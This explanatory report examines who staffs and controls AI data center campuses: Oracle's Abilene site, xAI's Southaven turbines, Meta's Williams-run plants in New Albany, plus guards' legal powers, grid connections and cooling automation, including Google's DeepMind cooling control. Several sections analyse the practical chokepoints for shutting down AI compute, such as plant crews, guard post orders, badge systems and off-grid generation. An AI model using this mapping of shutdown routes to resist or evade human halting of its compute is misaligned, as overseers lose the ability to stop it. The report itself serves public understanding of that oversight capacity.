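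An employer can remove its own staff quickly. On Monday, September 14, 2026, Oracle told some employees that this was their last working day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day*. Two working days earlier, Oracle had disclosed that it was adding $700 million to its restructuring reserve. Millward (2026), in *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, found from former employees' posts that the cuts reached the cloud unit that runs Oracle's data centers.

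Oracle's job cuts seem to have reached Abilene too. People Matters' *Oracle cuts jobs at Abilene data centre tied to OpenAI's Stargate project* reports that one worker received a termination email early in the morning but only understood what had happened when the badge stopped working at the entrance. The story relies on employees' accounts, many of them on Reddit, and doesn't give the worker's job. Oracle had not commented. If the account is accurate, Oracle took away two of the five conditions, being present and being allowed, before the worker reached the door, while the worker's ability was unchanged.

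An operator can't dismiss a contract worker in this way, but it can cancel her badge, and the contractor then has to find her another site or let her go. It can also replace the entire crew by giving the contract to another contractor. Her employer may change hands as well, since Sheehan and Opitz expect private equity firms to buy up and merge the many small regional contractors in this market. She could then work in the same hall for years under several owners.

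Employees and contract workers also learn the job from different people. Oracle's trainee program at Abilene lasts three months, with groups due to start in June, August and November 2026. The company also advertised full-time jobs reserved for trainees who had started there in November 2025, so it was planning to bring in beginners in the same autumn that it apparently let other Abilene staff go. Oracle expects its technicians to follow written procedures strictly, take direction, and know when to act on their own and when to pass a problem on. A contractor's technicians learn from the contractor and from the manufacturers that certify people on their equipment.

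Sheehan and Opitz list turnover among the risks an investor should check but don't give a rate. At Abilene, even the longest-serving technician has worked in the operating halls for little more than a year.

Few of these people ever need to speak to anyone at the AI company. An Oracle technician at Abilene gets work through Oracle's ticketing system, passes difficult problems to Oracle's cloud teams and hands finished servers to another Oracle department. The technician could spend years repairing the machines that train OpenAI's models without meeting an OpenAI employee, and a contractor's pipefitter would be even less likely to meet one. If a caller claimed to be from OpenAI, neither could easily tell whether it was true.

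At its own sites, by contrast, xAI can directly instruct its facilities technicians. It can also directly dismiss them if they refuse or shut down something it wanted to keep running.

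## Who runs the power plants on site

A gas plant beside a data center has its own crew, which may work for yet another company. Its operators routinely start and stop generators, so they have more direct control over the power supply than almost anyone else on the campus. Companies staff these plants in at least four ways.

| Site | Company that runs the plant | Type of company | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
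| Southaven, Mississippi | MZX Tech | Affiliate of the AI company, xAI | 69 temporary turbines, with 41 permanent ones to follow |
| New Albany, Ohio | Will-Power, part of Williams | Energy company | 15 turbines and 15 engines at each of two plants |
| Shackelford County, Texas | VoltaGrid | Specialist in small generators | 210 approved units |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Data center developer | Gas turbines, alongside a grid connection |

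Permits and siting approvals name an operator, the company the state holds responsible for running the plant. Often this is a limited liability company that a larger business created for one site. It may have no employees, in which case the crew works for the parent company or a contractor and may take orders from them instead of the company named on the permit.

### Southaven: an affiliate of the AI company

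xAI is now part of SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. Its plant at Southaven, just south of the Tennessee border, supplies a data center called Colossus 2. Under the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which took effect on July 30, the operator is MZX Tech LLC, which also owns the land. In SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), the AI company announced the same agreement as its own and didn't mention MZX Tech.

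Because the turbines sit on trailers, Mississippi classed them as mobile sources of pollution, which need no air permit as long as each one leaves within twelve months. The first arrived on August 1, 2025. That month a consultant told the state that the company planned to have 16, according to a letter to Elon Musk from Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026). There were 18 by the end of August, at least 27 by early January and about 60 by the middle of June. Nine more came in July, the last two on the final day the order allowed. By the order's estimates, the 69 turbines produce about 1.7 GW, more than the 1.2 GW permanent plant that will replace them.

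The order sets a date for each turbine to stop. Eleven had to stop by the end of August 2026, 16 more must stop by the end of December, and the remaining 42 have dates between March and July 2027. Every two weeks, MZX Tech has to report which turbines it has shut down. If it breaks a condition for one of them, that turbine immediately loses its status as a mobile source and needs a permit like any other power plant. The penalty is legal, so someone on the crew would still have to shut the turbine down after the state told the company and the company told its supervisors.

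Others want the turbines to stop sooner. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in April 2026 over the missing permits. Pallone thinks the mobile classification is plainly wrong and quotes a January 2026 rule in which the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote that it regulates even portable turbines as stationary sources. Mississippi takes the opposite view and agreed in the order that MZX Tech had broken no state permitting rule. If a judge agreed with Pallone, the company might have to shut down turbines that the state allows it to run.

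The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. In a filing that Pallone quotes in his letter, the department warned that cutting off electricity to Grok, xAI's AI model, would put national security at risk because the military relies on it. A state regulator, a federal judge and the Justice Department may therefore all have a say in how long the turbines run, and they may disagree. None of them employs anyone at the plant, so their decisions have to reach the operators through xAI.

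The order doesn't cover who employs the crew or how large it is. xAI has advertised for operations and maintenance staff in Southaven, so it probably employs some of the crew directly. Others may work for Solaris, an energy equipment company that supplies turbines for the site, since suppliers of rented turbines often send their own technicians to maintain them. According to Pallone's letter, Musk also recently spent about $1 billion to buy a company that owns and operates one of the world's largest fleets of mobile gas turbines. If that company's technicians work at Southaven, they may have a different employer from xAI's staff, but Musk would be in charge of both companies.

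The site has also changed quickly, which makes it harder to know well. It had 27 turbines in January 2026 and 69 by the middle of July. Over the following year, all 69 are due to leave while 41 permanent ones start up. The temporary turbines are of three makes, one of them in several generations. Even a fully trained turbine operator may not know which machine feeds which part of the data center in a given month.

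### New Albany: an energy company

Meta took a different approach in Ohio, where an energy company owns and runs the plants. Williams, a gas pipeline company based in Tulsa, built two of them next to Meta's data centers in New Albany through a subsidiary called Will-Power. The two plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, each have an official capacity of 200 MW.

The Ohio Power Siting Board approved Socrates North as a plant that Will-Power would build and operate and whose power Sidecat, a Meta affiliate, would use (*OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant*, 2025). The board had approved Socrates South on the same terms three months earlier (Scioto Post, *State Approves New Natural Gas Power Plant to Serve Data Centers*, 2025). Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* (2026) lists Meta as the developer and operator of the whole site, but it too names Williams as the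 operator of the power plants.

The local public did not learn this at first. At a public meeting in March 2025, a Will-Power representative would say only, "We have one customer, an industrial company," according to The Reporting Project's *Williams energy company offers details of power plant*.

Socrates South began operating in August 2026, according to *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity* by Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026), who campaign for this type of off-grid power. Williams told investors in November that it would put the second plant into service that week, according to MarketBeat's machine-written summary, *What Williams Companies (WMB) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026).

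According to Williams' job advertisement *Operations Supervisor*, the supervisor at New Albany reports to a Williams operations manager and leads the shift operators, mechanics, and instrument and electrical technicians. The supervisor is also the customer's main contact, so if someone at Meta wanted the plant to stop, the request would normally go to the supervisor, and the shift operators would wait to hear from Williams.

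In July 2026, Williams announced that the investment firm Blackstone and others would provide $5.34 billion for a noncontrolling 49 percent share of five power projects, including Socrates. Williams keeps commercial and operational control, so Blackstone could complain to Williams about how it runs the plants but couldn't give the crews orders.

Meta can stop its own computers without Williams's help by turning them off or opening breakers on its own side. It needs Williams only if it wants the power supply to stop, perhaps because it no longer trusts the controls in its own halls. Williams's crew could shut down the generators without Meta's agreement, and the halls would then run on whatever batteries and standby generators they have.

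MarketBeat reports that Williams's power projects rely on "take-or-pay" income, meaning the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses the electricity. Williams would therefore lose little or nothing if Meta asked for a shutdown. If Williams stopped supplying power on its own judgment, it would be failing to deliver what Meta pays for. An operator there could justify a shutdown much more easily if Meta requested it than if the operator acted alone.

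The same company may soon run several more plants nearby. Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant* reports that Will-Power has approval for a third plant, of 250 MW, for Sidecat and has begun the approval process for a fourth, of 500 MW. Together, the four would supply 1,150 MW around New Albany. The supervisor's job already covers more than one site, and Williams expects its technicians to travel between locations. EdgeConneX, a data center company, has two plants of its own under construction in the same city, so New Albany will have at least two kinds of operator.

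### Shackelford County and Abilene: a specialist and a developer

VoltaGrid supplies power from fleets of small gas generators, and it has approval for 210 of them in Shackelford County, near Abilene. As at New Albany, a customer who wanted the plant to stop would have to ask the company that runs it, whose supervisors would instruct the crew.

A specialist company's crew is easier to replace, however. VoltaGrid can use the same kind of generator at many sites, so if a technician in Shackelford County refused an order, the company could send one from another site who already knew the machines, though not the local connections. A technician who refused at a plant with an unusual mixture of equipment would be harder to replace.

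At Abilene, the plant technicians work directly for the site's developer, Crusoe. Crusoe also built the data halls and may run their power equipment. If it does, one Crusoe manager could direct both the people who make the electricity and the people who distribute it. This would be the only arrangement described here that puts both jobs under a company that is neither the AI developer nor an energy company. OpenAI, whose models run at Abilene, would have to go through Oracle to reach these workers.

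The number of plant technicians at Abilene is hard to estimate because it is unclear whether Oracle's forecast of 1,000 long-term jobs on the campus includes Crusoe's staff. Abilene also has a grid connection, so the plant crew controls only part of the campus's power.

### What an operator does on a shift

A plant operator spends most of a shift checking that machines are working normally. Williams' *Operations Technician (Shift Operations)*, a job advertisement for its Ohio data center projects, describes rotating shifts of 10 to 12 hours, including nights, weekends and holidays, with extra time on call. Technicians inspect equipment, read technical drawings, keep logs, find faults and help with routine maintenance. They also have to know the plant's permits, because a turbine can run normally and still exceed an emissions limit.

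The work covers gas turbines, piston engines, generators and the medium-voltage equipment that sends the power out, so these operators know some of the breakers between the plant and the data center, though not necessarily the ones inside the halls. Williams prefers applicants with experience in oil and gas. For the most junior grade, it prefers but does not require at least six months' experience, or an internship and a two-year degree.

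Larger plants often divide the work between a control room and the field. A control room operator watches temperatures, pressures, vibration and output on screens, while a field operator walks around the machines, listens for trouble and checks things that have no sensor. One person may do both jobs at different times. AbilityLinks' *Operations Technician (SPC Rowan)*, a job advertisement for a conventional power plant, requires two to five years' recent experience as a control room and field operator.

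An operator usually starts a generator by giving a command. The machine's controller then brings the turbine up to speed, matches the generator to the others already running and connects it, after which the load rises. The controller also shuts the machine down automatically if it detects dangerous vibration or heat. Operators routinely stop generators for cleaning, repairs and low demand, normally when other machines can carry the load. A crew may therefore have stopped each of its turbines dozens of times without ever cutting power to the data center.

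Operators give most of these commands on a screen, which doesn't have to be at the plant. Modern turbines and engines can send their readings to a distant control center, and if the owner allows it, staff there can also start and stop the machines. This helps companies with many small generators the most, because one person can watch several sites and send a technician only when something breaks. Turbine makers often monitor the readings too, to predict when a part will fail.

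Williams prefers supervisors who can find faults using SCADA, software for monitoring and controlling equipment remotely, and a "data historian", which stores past readings. This doesn't establish that anyone in Tulsa can start the New Albany generators. Williams also requires operators to work nights, so it evidently doesn't plan to run the plants by remote control alone.

If a plant depended on a remote center, the only person available to stop its generators at night might be in another state, working for several customers at once and unable to see the site.

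Operators rely on sensors even when they are on site because a large fleet takes so long to inspect in person. If a technician took ten minutes per generator, inspecting a fleet the size of VoltaGrid's, with 210 generators, would take 35 hours. Three people doing nothing else would need nearly all of a 12-hour shift. At the same rate, one person could inspect a 30-machine plant like Socrates South in five hours.

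### How many people it takes

The number of workers a plant needs depends partly on its type. A *simple-cycle* plant burns gas in a turbine that drives a generator, and the hot exhaust goes up the stack. A *combined-cycle* plant uses that exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. It produces more electricity from the same gas but takes longer to build, so developers in a hurry tend to buy simple-cycle turbines and piston engines. A large combined-cycle plant may have only a few very large machines, while a plant of small generators can have dozens or hundreds.

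Ohio Senate President McColley (2025) told the state's siting board in *Support for Will-Power Project Socrates South Generation Site* that the project would create 40 permanent full-time operating jobs. He was writing in support of the plant, so the figure is a promise, not a count of workers. His letter concerned Socrates South, but the figure may cover both plants.

Williams expects about 250 "corporate and operations jobs" at Project Argo, a 2.5 GW plant for another data center customer in Texas, according to Business News This Week's *Williams Advances 2.5-GW Power Project*. For comparison, a county official expected 25 to 30 permanent jobs at a 1,050 MW combined-cycle plant that a developer planned in Harrison County, Ohio, according to Bricker Graydon's *Harrison County power plant will bring jobs tax revenue*. Bricker Graydon's *EmberClear investing nearly $1B in 1,050-MW Harrison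 combined-cycle plant* gives the number as more than 20.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Promised jobs | Jobs per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison County, combined-cycle | 1,050 | 25 to 30 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| Project Argo | 2,500 | about 250 | 10 |
| Socrates, if 40 jobs cover both plants | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Socrates South, if 40 jobs are for it alone | 200 | 40 | 20 |

On these figures, plants built for data centers need roughly four to eight times as many people per megawatt as the combined-cycle plant. Some of Argo's jobs are corporate, so its real rate may be lower. The difference is plausible because a plant with thirty generators has thirty sets of filters, pumps, igniters and sensors to maintain. At Socrates the generators average less than 9 MW each.

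The night crew is small either way. If 10 of the 40 people at Socrates work only days, the other 30 can keep six people on duty around the clock. If those six cover both plants, each plant would have three people at night for 30 generators. At Harrison County, if 20 people worked shifts, four at a time would run a plant with a capacity of more than a gigawatt.

These rates don't work well for Southaven, whose permanent plant will have 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Scaling the Socrates figures by megawatts gives a crew of 120 to 240, while scaling them by number of machines gives 27 to 55. The lower range is probably closer, because a 30 MW turbine doesn't need three times as many people as a 10 MW one, and Harrison County's developer expected to run a far larger plant than Socrates with fewer people. Scaling by number of machines gives 140 to 280 people for VoltaGrid's 210 generators,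 which is probably too high because identical machines are easier to look after and a specialist company can share staff among sites.

Even by the higher estimates, the plant crew would be a minority on a gigawatt campus with several hundred permanent workers. Building the plants also takes many people. McColley expected 1,000 temporary construction jobs, while Fisher and Abi-Nader put the number at Socrates South at more than 6,300, which may include everyone who worked there at any time.

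### Why a grid connection matters

If a campus buys power from the grid, the utility's staff can disconnect it, and they work for neither the AI company nor the data center's owner. A public official who wanted the power off could ask the utility, without help from anyone on the campus, although on-site generators might then take over.

The generators at Socrates supply only Sidecat's data center and have no physical connection to the grid, so no utility employee can cut the power. Only people who work for Williams, Meta or their contractors can do that. An official who wanted the power cut would have to persuade or compel one of those companies, or send someone to the site who could identify the right equipment without help from its staff.

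Fisher and Abi-Nader regard separation from the grid as an advantage, for good reasons. Socrates South opened 17 months after its first filing, while they put the typical permitting time for a gas plant on that region's grid at 7.4 years. Other customers also don't pay for new power lines to serve the data center. But the separation also means that grid operators can't turn the plant off.

According to Cleanview, only some buildings on Meta's campus are off the grid, and Meta will probably connect those when its ten-year agreement with Williams expires. Until then, a utility could disconnect the other buildings but would have no control over the off-grid ones.

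At a site like Abilene, which has both grid power and on-site turbines, the utility can cut the grid supply and the plant crew can stop the turbines. Neither can be sure of shutting down the whole campus alone, because the other source may be able to carry some or all of the load. To be sure of shutting it down, someone would need cooperation from at least two organizations, or from staff inside the data halls.

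Nuclear plants rarely serve as on-site power plants for data centers. The Vistra reactors from which Meta has agreed to buy power, for example, still feed the regional grid, according to WTOP News' *Meta lines up massive supply of nuclear power* (2026).

An off-grid gas plant still needs fuel from outside, so a pipeline company may have some control over the site. But that company may not be independent of the plant's operator. At Project Argo, Williams will build both the pipelines and the power plant, and one of its businesses will help manage the gas supply, so the generator crew and the people in charge of the fuel could answer to the same management.

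An off-grid plant also has to handle changes in demand by itself. When one data center drops off a large grid, thousands of other customers and generators absorb the effect, but an isolated plant's turbines suddenly have nowhere to send their electricity and may shut down to prevent damage. Will-Power's third New Albany plant will include 116 MW of batteries, partly to smooth out these changes. Batteries give the crew some time, but an abrupt order to stop would still be a problem for workers at both the plant and the data center. A careful shift operator at the plant would want to speak to the data hall staff, who work for a different company, before acting on the order.

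## Guards, police and who gets through the gate

Anyone who comes to a campus from outside to stop a turbine or open a breaker has to get past a guard. The guard probably can't work the electrical equipment, but a technician who can is no help if she can't get in, so the guard's orders matter as much as the technician's.

### What guards do, and on whose instructions

Guards check badges, identity documents and visitor lists at the gate and at some inner doors. They escort visitors who may not walk around alone, such as a vendor's electrician on his first visit. They also patrol and investigate alarms. Allied Universal's *Security Officer*, a job advertisement for data center patrols, describes the work as customer service, provided by carrying out security procedures, "site-specific policies" and sometimes emergency response.

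A guard's site-specific instructions usually come as *post orders*, which are written for one post, such as the main gate at night. The security company normally drafts them and the client approves them. They typically cover whom to admit, what to check, whom to phone at which hour, when to call the police and what to write in the log. If the orders require the duty manager's approval for anyone entering after 8 p.m., a guard who turns away an unapproved visitor at nine has done his job, even if the visitor had a good reason to come in.

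Operators don't publish their post orders, the written instructions for guards, so outsiders can't tell how many of these orders cover a visitor who has come to shut down a data hall. *Data Center Security* (2026), by Kroll, a consulting firm that sells crisis exercises, argues that organizations usually have plans but rarely rehearse who makes which decisions and when to refer a problem to superiors. A guard whose orders don't cover a request will probably keep the visitor waiting and call a supervisor.

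### Who employs them

Most data center guards seem to work for security contractors. Industry representatives in Virginia counted guards among the contract workers at a typical building, and the big security firms advertise for this work. In *Data Center Security That Scales from Build to Operations*, Allied Universal claims experience with more than 50 million square feet of data center projects since 2014. It also sells cleaning and other facility services to data centers, so a building's guards and cleaners may have the same employer. Salute, a data center services company that began with security, now offers guards from the start of construction through daily operation.

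The operator often has its own employee overseeing the contract guards. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, has advertised for a manager responsible for the contract guard force at a data center it owns in New Jersey (*Data Center Site Security Manager*). Amazon has advertised a similar job in Oregon at $24 to $42 an hour, according to *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing* (2026). Guards therefore get their instructions from the operator's security manager through the contractor's supervisor, much as contract technicians do.

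Guards earn less than most of the technicians they let in. *Security Guards*, a career guide from Arizona State University, gives median earnings of $37,998 a year for all security guards, or about $18 an hour for full-time work. Crusoe offered its power plant technicians roughly twice that. Data center guards may well earn more than the median, since operators want people who can handle the technology.

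The number of guards on a site is uncertain, and the largest claim comes from a company that sells guard services. In Securitas USA's *Scalable security solutions for the digital age*, Milton Plet, a senior vice president, says some clients need "hundreds of officers per data center". Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so 200 officers would cover 40 posts. That many officers would be four times the permanent staff of a typical Virginia building, so Plet is probably describing very large campuses, or sites where guards check thousands of construction workers. On a very large campus, guards could easily outnumber everyone else at night.

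It can't be the normal arrangement, because Plet also says that one client has more than 300 data centers, and even 100 officers at each would come to 30,000. According to MarketScale's *Unveiling Innovative Training for Specialized Data Center Security*, a summary of a Securitas podcast, Securitas plans to extend its data center training to over 10,000 officers.

### Why operators want more security

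Job postings that mention both "physical security" and "data centers" have nearly quadrupled since early 2020, according to Indeed data in *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing*. Much of that growth must have come before the events of 2026, because companies were building more data centers. The postings also include jobs other than guarding, such as a CoreWeave program manager paid at least $143,000 a year.

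Still, operators had new reasons to worry in 2026. In a March Gallup survey, seven in ten American adults opposed building AI data centers nearby. In one New Hampshire town, a petition against a proposed data center drew more than 25,000 signatures, about five times the town's population, and the developer withdrew. Hundreds of organizations in 42 states have formed to block such projects, according to a count in the Miami Herald.

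Nearly all local opposition to data centers is ordinary politics, but some has involved violence or threats. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at the house of a councilman who supported a local project, and left a note reading "No data centers", the Miami Herald reports. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against other local officials and the arrest of residents at public meetings. These incidents took place at homes and hearings, where a data center's own guards have no role.

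Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports on unpublished documents that circulated among the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional intelligence centers. According to the news site SOFX, one of those centers, in Northern Virginia, warned that anti-government extremists had done early planning for attacks on data centers and other infrastructure. Without the documents, it is hard to judge how serious that planning was.

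American-owned data centers have also become targets in a war. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company said the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted power delivery, Fortune (2026) reported. Guards can do little about a military drone, except perhaps help people evacuate.

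The strikes may nevertheless have increased demand for guards. By the end of April, a Salute executive was describing "an incredible uptick" in inquiries over the previous few weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). More than a year earlier, after the killing of a health insurance chief executive, an Allied Universal executive told Fortune (2025) that "demand for the security business follows events." Inquiries don't always become contracts, and both men work for companies that gain business when people are alarmed.

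The FBI has also increased its outreach to data center owners and operators about physical and digital threats, and its Northern Virginia office is in regular contact with an industry group that shares warnings. But operators don't have to follow the FBI's advice. Federal rules require nuclear power plants to have armed guards, and some former officials and lawyers told Bloomberg Government that data centers should perhaps move closer to that standard. As of April, the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new security rules for data centers. The owners, many of them large technology companies, decide how to protect their sites, so guards' orders mostly reflect what a private company wants.

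### People who are already inside

Fences do little to protect a site from people who are allowed inside. In a 2026 survey by the trade association AFCOM, more than half of the data center professionals named human threats, from inside or outside, as the biggest security risk. Plet considers insiders one of the most significant problems because so many employees, contractors and vendors need access.

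Construction makes controlling who gets in much harder. Locksmith Ledger's *Growing Opportunities in Data Center Security* describes sites with 5,000 to 7,000 workers next to halls already in operation. The risks it lists include badges that stay active after their holders have finished the job, and a shortage of guards. The operator can cancel a badge in time only if the subcontractor promptly reports that the worker has left, and a large project may have dozens of subcontractors.

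Guards may also be the first to notice a colleague behaving strangely, perhaps by turning up at odd hours. Kroll argues that insider programs usually fail because each department knows something and nobody puts it together. When the guards are contractors, another company holds some of that information.

### Patrol robots

Some data centers now use robot dogs, according to Bloomberg Government. A patrol robot typically carries cameras and other sensors along a route and sends an alert when it detects something unexpected. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2021 study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Ilic-Godfrey wrote that businesses often leased such machines because they were new and costly. She expected the machines and better cameras to let fewer guards cover the same area, though people would still have to answer the alerts.

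That fits what the security firms now expect. Plet predicts "dark" data centers, with hardly anyone on site, where staff elsewhere watch the cameras and send someone when needed. A technician arriving at night would have to persuade someone over an intercom, who might be in another state, to let them in. For now, demand for guards is growing, so robots seem to be supplementing guards more than replacing them.

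### What a guard may lawfully do

A private guard in the United States gets most of his authority from the property owner. The owner can decide who comes in, and the guard acts for the owner when refusing entry or telling someone to leave. Someone who stays may be trespassing, and the guard can call the police. State agencies license guards and usually require extra training or a permit before they may carry a gun, but in most states a license doesn't make a guard a police officer.

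| | Private guard | Police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The owner or tenant, through a contract | The law |
| Arrest | In most states, about what any private person may do | On probable cause that someone has committed a crime |
| Search | With consent, often as a condition of entry | With a warrant, consent or a recognized exception |
| Force | Reasonable force, mainly to protect people or remove a trespasser | Reasonable force, including to make an arrest or carry out a warrant |

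Most states let private people arrest someone for a serious crime, and often for a lesser one they witness, but they must hand the person to the police promptly. A guard who makes an unlawful arrest can face a lawsuit or criminal charges, and so can his employer. Many security companies therefore tell guards to observe and report instead of detaining anyone.

Private guards can search people more freely than police can. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and the Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that it doesn't cover private people acting on their own. An operator can require a bag search of everyone who enters, every day. But if the police ask a guard to search someone for them, a court may treat the guard as their agent and apply the constitutional limits.

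Some states give guards more power. Virginia lets registered armed security officers arrest people for offenses they witness on the premises they protect. South Carolina gives licensed guards the same power of arrest as a sheriff's deputy on the property they guard. Operators can also hire off-duty police officers, who generally keep their police powers. These officers' orders from the data center could conflict with their legal duties to the public.

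### When officials arrive

Police with a search warrant don't need the guard's permission to enter. They may also enter without a warrant in an emergency, for instance if they believe someone inside is in danger. Otherwise they need consent from someone entitled to give it, and the guard may not be. He would normally ask for identification, call the manager named in his post orders, record the time and escort the officers once they are in. If he physically blocks officers who have a right to enter, he could be committing a crime, even if his employer told him to do it.

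After someone found a note threatening a shooting at a Georgia campus run by the data center company QTS, managers evacuated part of the campus and the police searched the site. Once the officers judged it safe, they "turned control back over to management", according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center*. The police took charge of the search, but nothing in their account suggests that they tried to run the data center.

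Firefighters usually get in fastest. The guard is supposed to open the gate, direct them to the alarm and tell them who may still be inside. Delaying them can be a crime, and they have their own authority over a building's power during a fire.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer can refuse entry to a federal workplace safety inspector who has no warrant. The inspector can then get one from a court, under a lower standard than police must meet in a criminal case. But pollution permits commonly require the operator to let inspectors in, which matters at a campus with its own gas plant. A guard can't be expected to know which rule applies, so his orders should tell him to call someone who does.

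A warrant to enter lets officials look around or collect evidence, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to shut the site down. Officials would still need a technician's help, for example to find out which breaker feeds which hall.

### The gate during a shutdown

The engineer who lives ninety minutes away might drive in to open the breakers by hand. If her badge works and her name is on the list, the guard has no reason to stop her and may not know why she has come.

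An engineer from the AI company that rents the hall could have more trouble getting in. If the colocation operator hasn't approved her visit, the guard will call the operator's duty manager. That manager may have just refused to tell his own technicians to cut the power, and he can also keep out the engineer who would cut it herself. The tenant may have a right under its lease to enter the hall, but the guard probably won't know the lease's terms, and the dispute between the two companies could last long after the engineer has left.

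A campus with an on-site power plant may have a second gate. Where an energy company runs the plant, as Williams does in New Albany, it can keep its own list of approved visitors, and someone the data center would admit may not be on it. Anyone trying to stop both the generators and the backup supply might need both companies to let them in.

A guard can also let in the wrong person, such as someone in a convincing uniform who claims there is an emergency. A technician who gets an urgent call from a stranger faces much the same problem. The usual safeguard is to check by calling a number the guard already has, which takes time and depends on somebody answering.

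On an ordinary night, guards mostly rely on a badge system that lists who may enter and which doors each person can open. Whoever can change those records can let a technician in or keep one out without speaking to the guard.

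## What software controls, and how far it replaces people

Besides the badge system, a data center has programs that speed up pumps, set water temperatures, start generators and sort alarms for the night crew. This automation lets a 250,000-square-foot building run with perhaps seven people in it at 3 a.m. Whether it could run with none depends on which tasks still need a person to approve them or carry them out.

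### Layers of control

Protective devices act without human approval, because damage would occur before anyone could respond. A relay trips a breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault, a chiller stops if its internal pressure gets too high, and a server shuts down if its chips overheat. People set the limits in advance, and afterward someone normally has to find the cause before restarting the equipment.

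Local controllers are small computers that each run one machine or a few. A controller compares a measurement with a target value, called a setpoint, and adjusts the machine until the two match. If the water leaving a chiller is too warm, the controller increases the chiller's cooling. It makes these adjustments all day without anyone's approval. A technician can usually switch the machine to manual at its own panel.

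The building management system (BMS) coordinates the local controllers, using readings from the whole building to determine which machines run and at what setpoints. Most chiller plants follow fixed rules that engineers write from experience and basic physics, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). People approve the rules once rather than approving each action. Operators watch the results on screens and can override a setting. Electrical equipment often has its own monitoring system, so the cooling software may have no control over breakers.

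Some data centers have added AI on top of the BMS because fixed rules can't cover every combination of weather, load and worn equipment. The AI learns from past readings which setpoints use the least energy. At some sites an operator decides whether to apply its setpoints, and at others it sends them straight to the BMS.

The newest tools use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarize alarms or draft procedures. According to Donnellan and colleagues, some of the largest developers of data center management software are now adding language-model features. These tools mostly produce text, which doesn't affect the equipment until a person acts on it, though that would change if an operator connected one to the controls.

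| Layer | Example | Does a person approve each action? | How a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective devices | A breaker trips on a fault | No | Usually only afterward, by restarting the equipment |
| Local controllers | A pump speeds up | No | Switches the machine to manual |
| Building management system | A second chiller starts | No, only the rules | Overrides the setting on a screen |
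| AI that chooses setpoints | The chilled water gets warmer | At some sites | Returns control to the BMS rules |
| Language-model tools | A draft repair procedure appears | Yes | Ignores or corrects the text |

Protective devices, local controllers and building management systems are much older than today's AI, and they already let a small crew run a large building. AI can therefore replace people only in the work those systems still leave to a crew.

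### Google's cooling: from advice to control

Cooling suits AI because it has many possible settings and an electricity meter soon shows their effect. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how, in early work together, Google and its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some of the networks predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid settings likely to break a limit.

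At this stage the system made recommendations, and data center managers decided whether to follow them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In a test at a working data center, it cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent, which reduced the site's overhead (the energy used by everything except the computers) by 15 percent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2018 criticism that the 40 percent claim lacked peer review and reproducibility.

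The AI's cooling recommendations saved energy, but operators told Google that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the savings were possible without that work. In response, Google let the AI control the cooling directly at several data centers, as Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*.

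Every five minutes, the system took readings from the site and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings it was unsure about and any that broke limits the operators had set. It sent its choice to the data center, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the ordinary rules would take over. Google kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for safety. Over nine months, the improvement over past performance grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent.

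MIT Technology Review described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", while Gasparik and colleagues stressed that it worked under expert supervision. Both descriptions are fair, because the algorithm acted without approval for each step, but people could end its control of the cooling at any time.

To use that power well, an operator has to recognize when something is wrong. Some of the AI's choices surprised the people supervising it. In winter, for example, it learned to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. An operator looking at a screen may not be able to tell whether an unusual setting is clever or a mistake.

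### A trial in two ordinary buildings

Luo and colleagues report a later trial in which researchers from DeepMind and Google worked with the building equipment company Trane to test a similar system outside data centers. One site was a cooling plant for several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's ordinary rules ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand, and left out the first two hours after every handover. With the AI in control, the cooling used about 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other site. Those savings are smaller than Google's, but alternating days is a stricter test than comparing with past records. The team had also tuned the ordinary rules beforehand, which left less room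 for improvement.

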